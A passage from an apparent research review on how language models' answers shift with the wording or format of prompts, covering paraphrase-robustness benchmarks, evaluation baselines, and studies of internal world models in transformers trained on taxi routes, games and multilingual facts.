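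On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the older scoring method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with a judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent with a judge, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the older scoring method already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, both methods gave a rank correlation of about 0.96. This makes it unlikely that the judge was hiding real differences.

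So rigid scoring probably produced many of the largest swings. But the output distributions may still have changed, because the older method compares probabilities while the judge reads a single greedy reply. A greedy reply is produced by always picking the most likely token, so it can stay the same when the probabilities change.

Even the greedy replies changed more than the steady accuracy suggests. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, they reached the same verdict under every template, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have little effect. The verdict varied for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

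Accuracy conceals these changes because they cancel out. If a new template changes 50 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 10% of the answers have changed.

### Changes in individual answers

Faghih and colleagues looked for this cancelling in 13 models, from the tiny Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. They reworded factual questions (from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and mathematics questions (from GSM8K and MATH-500), took one greedy answer to each wording, and labelled it. The labels for factual questions were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Average accuracy usually changed by 5 percentage points or less, and never by more than 7.3. Yet for some models, the label changed with the wording on nearly half of the questions in a benchmark.

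On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% with the original wordings, and the same accuracy when each question got its most common label across all wordings. But the two labels differed for 23% of the questions.

On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, yet its answers to 47% of them got different labels under different wordings. Most of those changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. The labels also miss some changes. A model that answers "Lyon" under one wording and "Marseille" under another counts as perfectly consistent if both answers are wrong.

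### Faulty paraphrases

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases for this study and also checked them, with help from a smaller model that tested whether each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. Faghih and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, which raised the agreement to about 98%.

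With the stricter check, the share of questions on which the original answer differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strictly they filter the paraphrases. That holds for the weaker models, but between a third and a half of the apparent sensitivity of the two GPT-4.1 models disappeared. Having slightly fewer paraphrases per question may explain part of the drop.

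Paraphrasing is riskier when a prompt contains detailed instructions. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small open models sort 4,000 news articles into four categories. The models had to return the category in JSON, a format that programs can read, along with phrases copied from the article. Maiti and Chowdhury ran a base prompt and three rewordings three times each at a temperature of 0.2.

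Qwen2.5-7B produced valid JSON in 99% of its replies to the base prompt, but in only 31% of its replies to the first and third rewordings. Under each rewording, it still picked the same category as under the base prompt for 94% or 95% of the articles. When the base prompt was run three times, it picked the same category every time for 97.7% of the articles, so rewording had a small effect beyond random variation.

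Maiti and Chowdhury describe the four prompts as having identical requirements, but only the base prompt and the second rewording ask for a list of three phrases. The first and third rewordings, which caused the failures, say only that the field must contain three phrases. In the paper's example of a failure, Qwen2.5 wrote the three phrases in a row without putting them in a list. The reply was still a mistake, because every prompt asked for JSON, but the rewording had also made the instruction less explicit. The difference in wording can't explain all the failures, since Llama-3-8B did worst on the first and second rewordings. A limit of 150 tokens per reply may also have cut some JSON short.

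These failures wouldn't matter to someone who only wants the category, but they would break a program that expects JSON. Whether format errors are scoring artefacts therefore depends on what the user asked for.

### Repeated runs as a baseline

Even greedy replies vary a little from run to run, partly because of the rounding effects that Fu and colleagues measured. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, a follow-up to their first study, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice on GSM8K with identical greedy settings, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the verdicts on paraphrases changed. For GPT-4.1-mini, 1.0% of the verdicts on the original wordings changed, not far below the 1.4% that remained in the earlier study after stricter filtering. The two measures aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that this model depends very little on wording for simple mathematics.

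The follow-up also includes the best available comparison of rewording a question with rerunning it. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B answered 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question came in seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right under any wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers disagreed 17.2% of the time when the wordings differed and 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same.

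The gap between these two rates has a simple interpretation. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of a correct answer under two wordings. Two answers to the first wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two answers to the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One answer to each wording disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

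$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\bigr] = (p-q)^2$$

so the extra disagreement is the average squared difference between the two success probabilities. If an answer can only be right or wrong, $|p-q|$ is also the total variation between the two distributions. For Qwen-3 8B the extra disagreement is 0.106, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.33 (the square root). This could come from moderate differences on many questions. It could also come from about a tenth of the comparisons, if one wording always succeeds in those and the other always fails.

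Other combinations showed smaller effects. Using five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of all five being correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

A baseline is especially important when researchers count every question with any disagreement. If each of 12 answers has a 1% chance of a random error, about 11% of questions will show some disagreement even if wording has no effect. The follow-up's main experiments tested more than 20 models, with one greedy answer per wording. The median model got 20% of GSM8K questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. The figure was 37% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 55% for TruthfulQA. Part of this is noise, since rerunning the models changed the number of successful wordings for 5.5% to 11.6% of GSM8K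 questions.

The follow-up supports Hua and colleagues on rankings. Ordering models by their accuracy on the original questions gave almost the same ranking as ordering them by their average success over all wordings. Hua and colleagues' broader claim, that sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models, doesn't hold for individual answers. Even with checked paraphrases, lenient scoring and a baseline of repeated runs, wording still affects which questions a model gets right.

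### Reasoning models and newer models

Qwen-3 models can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. The follow-up tested six sizes of Qwen-3 in both modes. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows the average share of questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings but not others.

| Benchmark | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 25.9% | 19.1% |
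| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 29.5% | 32.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.7% | 48.9% |

Reasoning made the models less dependent on wording in mathematics, but not elsewhere. Faghih and colleagues found in their first study that reasoning improved consistency on average, but that study didn't include MMLU or BFCL. The MMLU result is surprising because reasoning also lowered accuracy there, by 3.0 points on average and 7.1 points for the largest model. A program extracted the final answers from the MMLU replies, and it may have failed more often on replies with long reasoning.

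De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, report much greater instability in seven models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. The share of stable results ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, they used only 19 problems in eight versions each, with one run per version at temperature 0.7. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Instead, they used a small language model to measure how similar each solution was to a reference solution, and called a result stable if this similarity changed by less than 0.05. A solution with the wrong number but familiar phrasing can therefore score higher than a correct solution in unusual words.

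The stability rates are poor evidence of how much wording affects reasoning models. One of the eight versions was the unchanged problem, and de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that another, which added contrasting scenarios, doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. The published percentages match counts out of 152, or 19 × 8, so they seem to include both versions. The experiment also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. De Zarzà and colleagues claim that larger models are less robust, but gpt-oss-120b's stability rate was 64.5%, far higher than the smaller gpt-oss-20b's.

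The newest model Faghih and colleagues tested is GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026. On BFCL, it had nearly the same average success over all wordings as the much weaker Qwen-3 1.7B, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on every one of five wordings. These figures may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

### Wording sensitivity as generalization error

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat sensitivity to wording as a generalization error, a failure to apply what a model has learned to new cases. Training teaches a model to map sequences of tokens to answers, and they argue that a model that generalizes well should also learn to map meanings to answers. A model whose answers depend on the phrasing has overfitted to particular sequences, so the spread of its answers to one phrasing is a poor guide to how uncertain it is about the question.

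Their remedy is to sample answers to many paraphrases. If $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the wordings of a question with meaning $c$, and $Q(t_i)$ is the model's answer distribution for one of them, they take the model's distribution for the meaning to be the average:

$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(t_i)$$

Cox and colleagues justify this average with a theorem from ergodic theory, but the law of large numbers is enough if the wordings are chosen at random. Giving every wording equal weight is more debatable. Someone who thinks phrasing is evidence about the writer would object that averaging throws that evidence away.

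They tested the idea on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. For each question they collected a fixed number of replies, measured how much the replies varied in meaning, and used this variation to predict whether an answer was wrong. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more variation than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

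| Replies from GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six to one wording | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| One to each of six wordings | 84.9% | 69.6% |
| Twelve to one wording | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Two to each of six wordings | 86.4% | 72.0% |

Six replies to six different wordings were at least as informative as twelve replies to one wording. Paraphrasing didn't lower accuracy, whereas a higher temperature improved the AUROC but lowered accuracy. Cox and colleagues call the improvement better calibration, but AUROC measures only whether wrong answers come with more uncertainty than right ones, not how well confidence matches accuracy. Training safety filters to ignore paraphrasing did improve that match in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), reducing their calibration error by up to 40%.

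The results suggest that a model is more likely to be wrong about a question if its answer depends on the wording. This is consistent with generalization error, but a simpler explanation is that when a model hasn't learned an answer, almost anything in the prompt can change its output.

Cox and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 2 with the chat version, which had further training on human feedback. Spreading 12 replies over six wordings instead of one raised the chat version's AUROC on TriviaQA from 79.2% to 83.6%, but the base version's only from 87.5% to 88.1%. In every comparison, wording also accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's replies than in the base version's. This agrees with what Chatterjee and colleagues found for paraphrases of open-ended requests. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and later changes in training may have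 removed the difference.

Asking a model to write its own paraphrases before answering works less well. Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA in their first study and reported that six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell.

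### Building a sound test

A tester should finalize the wordings before seeing any outputs, and have people or models that didn't write them check each one against the original. If a prompt has detailed instructions, they should check each requirement separately. The tester then collects several replies to every wording under identical settings, and compares how much replies to different wordings disagree with how much replies to the same wording disagree.

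The tester should score replies by their content and apply the same standard to every wording. For a system that takes actions, the tester can compare results instead of text. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two descriptions of a task as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, whatever steps the system takes.

A test should also include changes that ought to affect the answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) does this for 24 scenarios, comparing whole distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Paraphrases stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases in one set of results and 100% in the other. Removing relevant evidence made the distributions clearly less accurate, so the stability didn't come from ignoring the prompt. However, the order of information had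 an effect, and the paper doesn't claim that the measurements are stable under every rewording.

Few studies measure distributions, as this table shows.

| Study | Replies to each wording | What the researchers compared | Distributions or single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, with a judge | One, greedy | Correctness | Single answers |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | One, greedy | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | Single answers |
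| *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, main experiments | One, greedy | Correctness | Single answers |
| *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, controlled experiment | Five | Correctness | Distributions over right and wrong |
| Maiti and Chowdhury | Three | Category and valid format | Single answers, repeated |
| de Zarzà and colleagues | One, sampled | Similarity to a reference solution | Single answers |
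| Cox and colleagues | One to twelve | Variation in meaning | Distributions, from small samples |
| *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* | Uses the model's probabilities | Probabilities of possible states | Distributions |

Testing several wordings needn't take more replies than an ordinary benchmark run. The follow-up by Faghih and colleagues used two wordings for half of the questions, which took as many replies as using one wording for all of them. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this reliably estimated each model's average success to within 5 points. The baseline of repeated runs does take extra replies, but a tester can estimate it from a smaller sample, as they did with 102 to 150 questions per benchmark.

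## What inconsistency shows about a world model

When a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, something besides what the question asks has affected the output. The network may still have an internal representation of the subject, because a representation can be one of several influences on the output. Similarly, a driver who knows a city well can still take a wrong turn when tired.

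The correct internal state is hard to specify for ordinary language, so the clearest evidence comes from small worlds with known states. The most useful example is the set of transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes in 2024. All of them failed a consistency test, but in 2026 another group found a fairly accurate street map inside one of them and much poorer maps inside the others.

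### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues base two tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$, and let $A(s)$ be the set that a model accepts after history $s$. A model almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the tests count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, normally 0.01.

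The compression test uses two histories, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to the same state. The tester samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ and checks whether it also accepts them after $s_2$. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them, and the score is the average share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B_W$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $B_m$ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

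$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap (A(s_1) \setminus A(s_2))|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences between the states that appear in the model's outputs. Precision is the share of differences in the outputs that are real.

In the Connect-4 variant, the program that picks columns at random accepts every continuation after every history, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has a distinction recall of 0. Vafa and colleagues also give two example boards that no continuation shorter than four moves can tell apart, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both.

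### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", followed by a stop token. One training set used the shortest path for each real taxi ride, a second used shortest paths under simulated traffic, and a third used 91 million random walks through the streets. A state here is the current intersection paired with the destination.

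The trained models were good at the task. The shortest-path model found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of places. The table shows the models' results on two older tests and on the new ones. The location test used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the current intersection from the network's last layer.

| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
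|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the random-walk model, the probe nearly always identified the taxi's location, and the model's outputs distinguished different states almost perfectly. Yet for half of the states, the model accepted different continuations after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. A network can therefore contain information about the state while its outputs depend on more than that information.

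The compression score is a harsh measure. If 2.3% of continuations were mismatched in every pair, only half of the pairs would pass all 30 checks. When Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 1.00. The threshold also matters, since a pair fails if a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other. In a smaller run with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the random-walk model scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall. At $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, its compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold, though the random-walk model scores much better at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ than in the main table.

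Some failures may also be good predictions. The simulated traffic uses 50 randomly drawn sets of delays, so a taxi's earlier turns are evidence of which delays it faces. A perfect predictor could therefore predict different continuations after two routes to the same intersection. This can't explain the failures on random walks, where earlier turns don't help predict later ones once the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far are fixed. The test fixes all three, so the score of 0.50 reflects real errors.

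### Reconstructed maps and detours

Vafa and colleagues illustrated these errors by drawing the street map that a model's routes imply. They sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of places and gave them to an algorithm that starts with the true intersections. The algorithm adds the real streets wherever a route is legal. When the model makes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds an imaginary street, choosing the one that lets the route continue for the most turns.

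The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the ones below. When the researchers took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, with the same error rate as the model, the resulting map looked far more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't random. However, this control doesn't rule out a model that has the right map but sometimes loses track of its position, because such a model's errors wouldn't be random either.

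The detour test measures how much this matters in practice. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, making sure the taxi could still reach its destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced this to 66%, and a 10% chance reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, with 51% of its routes still valid when the chance of a detour was 75%.

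Training data made a similar difference in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Vafa and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had built, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The older tests gave both models similar results, but the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and the synthetic one 0.98. With random detours at 10% of moves, only 5% of the championship model's games remained fully legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's. Part of the compression gap may not be a fault, since the order in which experts reach a position can be evidence of how they will play next, but this is a weaker excuse for the illegal moves after detours.

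### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also adapted the tests for general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state in these puzzles is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement must be possible after both or after neither. The researchers gave a model two such sets of statements and asked which of five further statements were possible after each. The model failed the pair if its answers differed for any of the five.

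| Model | Accuracy on fully specified puzzles | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

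GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the compression test for only 21% of states. According to the paper's text, no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

This is weaker evidence than the taxi results, because nobody looked inside these models and the test requires ten judgements that are correct or at least match across the two versions. If a model got 16% of the judgements wrong, and its errors on the two versions were unrelated, all five pairs would agree only about 21% of the time, which is the same as GPT-4's score. So we would expect this result from a model that usually works out the arrangement correctly but makes mistakes in its reasoning. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much better at this kind of puzzle.

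### Inside the taxi models

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) followed up on the taxi experiment more thoroughly in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked for a representation of each intersection in the random-walk model by averaging the model's hidden states over many visits to that intersection. On new rides, they then identified the taxi's location by finding the average that best matched the current hidden state. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

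Decoding alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, so the researchers also edited that information. When the taxi was one move from its goal, they subtracted the vector for its actual intersection and added the vector for another, from which a different move led to the goal. In 200 such scenes, the model chose the right move for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections.

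The network also appeared to represent the streets. When the researchers added an intersection's vector and fed the model a legal move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of the streets tested. There were many exceptions, but this result is far more orderly than the tangled reconstructed map.

Beckmann and colleagues then returned to the compression test and examined 146 pairs of routes. Both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. They think the failures arise later, during the long continuations. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with vectors that have 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. This does little harm while the signal for the taxi's true location is strong. When that signal weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most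 active one, and the model may make a move that is legal there but impossible at the true location.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its goal, possibly because random walks in the training data almost never produced that situation. A test of this explanation kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression fell from 0.98 with the nearest destinations to 0.17 with the farthest, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Both routes still decoded to the right intersection in 419 of 420 cases.

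A more distant destination makes a continuation longer and harder in several ways, so this experiment can't prove that losing track of position caused the disagreements. An intervention gives better evidence. Adding the vector for the correct intersection throughout each ride raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore explains a good part of the failure, but about 31% of the pairs still failed with this correction.

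The design of transformers helps explain why two routes to the same place can still have different effects. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer can use every earlier token for each prediction, so next-token training doesn't force it to compress the past into one sufficient summary. The random-walk model seems to use this access to earlier tokens. It estimates its position partly from its representations of earlier positions, which differ between two routes to the same corner. When Beckmann and colleagues removed those representations, decoding accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 15%.

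Teoh and colleagues add a second training objective, predicting the network's next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a network met both objectives perfectly, each hidden state would contain all the information from the past needed to predict the future. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, the extra objective raised compression for a smaller random-walk model only from 0.523 to 0.556. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several future tokens at once improved compression and resistance to occasional detours in models trained on shortest paths.

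The internal states of the two models from the original study that learned from shortest paths look very different. Using the same method of averages, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. Editing the position rarely had the expected effect on the next move. These results seem to conflict with those of the earlier probes, which found the location more than 90% of the time in both models. The two groups used different decoders and measures of success, so the probes may have picked up information that is spread over the network's state without forming a clear signal for each intersection.

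All three models failed the compression test, but for different reasons. The random-walk model failed despite having a usable map, while the other two had poor maps. The outputs gave some hints of this difference, since the random-walk model did far better on distinction and detours, but the compression failures alone could not have revealed it.

### Misreading the request

An ordinary language model may also answer inconsistently when it represents the subject correctly but misreads what the user wants done with it. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tried to separate such misreadings from errors about the subject itself, using a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

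The model paraphrased English questions or translated them into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, then answered both versions. Because the rewordings were its own, it should, at least in principle, treat the two versions as equivalent. For questions about Olympic downhill medallists, its answers to the original and the paraphrase matched 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when it answered the original twice. In most mismatches, the two answers were different athletes, not different spellings of the same name.

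Poor translations explain little of the inconsistency. Native speakers found the translated instructions and question templates largely accurate. On benchmarks that had human translations, using them instead of the model's own lowered consistency in six out of seven comparisons. Arithmetic was a partial exception, since the model mistranslated at least one number in 19% of the Swedish questions.

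On four language benchmarks, the researchers then changed the instruction and the material separately. One task, XNLI, asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. When they translated only the instruction from English into German, the model gave the same answer as before 57.9% of the time. When they translated only the sentences, it did so 88.5% of the time. Translating the instruction changed more answers even though the sentences stayed the same, so those inconsistencies are poor evidence that the model lacked a stable representation of what the sentences meant.

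The pattern reversed for Belebele, a reading comprehension test with simple instructions. Consistency was 94.1% with a German instruction and 84.7% with German passages and questions. The model evidently understood the task but handled the material differently in the two languages. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that both kinds of error occur and that their balance depends on how hard the instruction is to interpret.

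They also found more direct signs that some knowledge was tied to a language. GPT-3.5 generally did better on questions about writers and companies when asked in the language of the country concerned. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across languages. If every language gave equal access to one shared store of facts, this advantage shouldn't exist. But the experiment measured only outputs, so it couldn't show whether the model stored the facts separately for each language or stored them together and failed to retrieve them in some languages.

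### Facts lost on the way to the output

Answering that requires looking at the intermediate layers. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examined two older open models using 2,619 facts, with questions in 12 languages for LLaMA2-7B and 7 for BLOOM-560M. Its main tool, the logit lens, takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and applies the scoring step that normally comes after the last layer. This shows roughly which words would score highest if the network stopped there.

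When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured "Ottawa" in English, but its final answer was the Chinese for "Toronto". When the models got a fact wrong, the correct answer typically rose in the rankings through the middle layers, then a wrong answer in the target language overtook it near the end.

They also directly compared the hidden states for one question in two languages. The states became very similar in the middle layers and diverged again towards the output. This could have happened because all the prompts ended with the equivalent of "The answer is:", so they also compared questions about different facts. From layer 12 of LLaMA2, the similarity between "the capital of Canada" in one language and "the capital of Spain" in another began to fall, while the similarity between two versions of the same fact stayed high until layer 28. The shared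 part of the representation therefore included some information about the particular answer.

If the last layers lose correct answers, skipping them should improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear function for each language that mapped a late layer's state directly to the final state, using examples that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, and answers became more consistent across languages. This is decent evidence that the models hold some facts in a form shared across languages and then lose them in the last layers. But the shortcut removed only about a sixth of LLaMA2's errors and a seventh of BLOOM's, so either it recovers lost answers imperfectly or many of the errors begin earlier.

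*PolyFact* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, in which "London" ranked high in the later layers while the Spanish "Londres" stayed low. Reinforcement learning that rewarded consistency across languages moved "Londres" ahead of "London". Training can therefore reduce inconsistency by improving how the model expresses a fact, without necessarily teaching it the fact.

### Internal representations that move with the format

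Other work suggests a problem deeper in the network. *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested each question in eight formats that differed only in the spaces and capital letters of labels such as "Question:" and "Options:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden states at the end of the prompt formed separate clusters for the different formats, and a simple classifier could identify the format from them more than 99% of the time.

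The clusters prove little because, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed, different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, so the format will leave some trace even if it has no effect on the answer. Stronger evidence is that answers were less consistent when the hidden states were farther apart. The rank correlation between the distance between two hidden states and the agreement between their answers ranged from −0.31 to −0.64 across tasks, and was generally strongest in the middle layers.

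Kang and colleagues interpret this as a deep failure to separate form from meaning. Their evidence is compatible with that interpretation but doesn't establish it. Distances between whole hidden states combine changes in content with changes in format, and the researchers chose the layer where the correlation was strongest. They also didn't test whether editing the hidden states to remove the format would make the answers agree, which would be necessary to show that the shift caused the inconsistency. They acknowledge that their hidden-state analysis is coarse-grained.

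Low confidence may partly explain inconsistency. In 13 of 17 settings, the same model was moderately more consistent on questions where it was more confident. When two options are nearly tied, a tiny disturbance can reverse the answer even if the network's representation of the question barely changes. Training on all eight formats made answers more consistent in some settings, but with new formats the share of questions with any disagreement rose from 18% to 21%, while accuracy rose from 76% to 92%. The training therefore didn't teach the model a general rule to ignore formatting.

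### What a failure rules out

Suppose two prompts convey the same state, but a model reliably gives them different output distributions, beyond what repeated runs or a faulty evaluator could explain. Then either the model inferred different states from the two prompts, or its outputs depend on something besides the state. Either way, a single correctly inferred state doesn't determine both distributions. This follows from the screening-off argument alone, so nothing found inside the network can overturn it. For example, the random-walk model contains a map, but its continuations still depended on how the taxi had reached the corner.

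A failure is much weaker evidence that the network has no representation of the state, because models that have one also fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models without a usable representation would fail a certain test, and 60% of models with one would fail it too. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a usable representation should lower that to 39% after seeing it fail. The size of the drop depends on the test. Models with a usable representation should fail often on a strict test with long continuations in unfamiliar situations, and rarely on simple questions of a kind common in their training.

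*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a classic result that no learner can, in general, learn exactly which continuations are legal from samples alone, even in worlds with finitely many states. It therefore uses a weaker requirement called soundness, under which the model must choose a legal move after every legal history. A sound model may still leave out some legal moves, and may leave out different ones after different routes to the same state.

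The case against an internal representation is strong when several kinds of evidence agree. The taxi models trained on shortest paths gave inconsistent outputs, small detours ruined their routes, averages of their hidden states rarely identified the intersection, and editing the position rarely changed the next move correctly. These models probably had no accurate, usable map, even though a probe could extract the taxi's location. For GPT-4's seating puzzles and GPT-3.5's Olympic medallists, we have only the outputs, so the inconsistency could come from a missing representation, a misread instruction or an error at the last step.

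## What consistency shows about a world model

A program can answer consistently without any model of how its subject works. Suppose it has two parts. The first rewrites each prompt into a standard form, so that both France questions become "capital of France". The second looks up the standard form in a table and draws a reply from the distribution stored there. If $c(p)$ is the standard form of prompt $p$ and $T$ is the table, the program's output distribution is

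$$\pi(\cdot \mid p) = T(c(p))$$

Prompts with the same intent have the same standard form, so they get the same distribution. If no two entries in the table are identical, prompts with different intents get different distributions. The program then meets both conditions of Definition 2.1 exactly, which an ordinary transformer almost never does.

A program that looks up routes in a table has no map to update. For the 4,580 Manhattan intersections in the taxi experiments, the table would need about 21 million entries, one for each ordered pair of intersections. If the city closes a street, someone with a map can cross it out and work out new routes, but the table keeps returning the old ones until someone replaces every entry that used the street. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument in 1981 about a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies.

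The rewriter, though, may need more than a good command of language, which is enough only for simple paraphrases. To give "How old was Mark Twain when he died?" and the same question about Samuel Clemens one standard form, it needs the fact that Twain and Clemens were the same man. In the Connect-4 variant, it has to count the discs in each column, and those counts are the state of the game. A program that does this represents the current state, which is roughly what researchers who study the insides of networks mean by a world model. It still has no rule for how states change, which is what a world model means in robotics.

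### A high score for a trivial program

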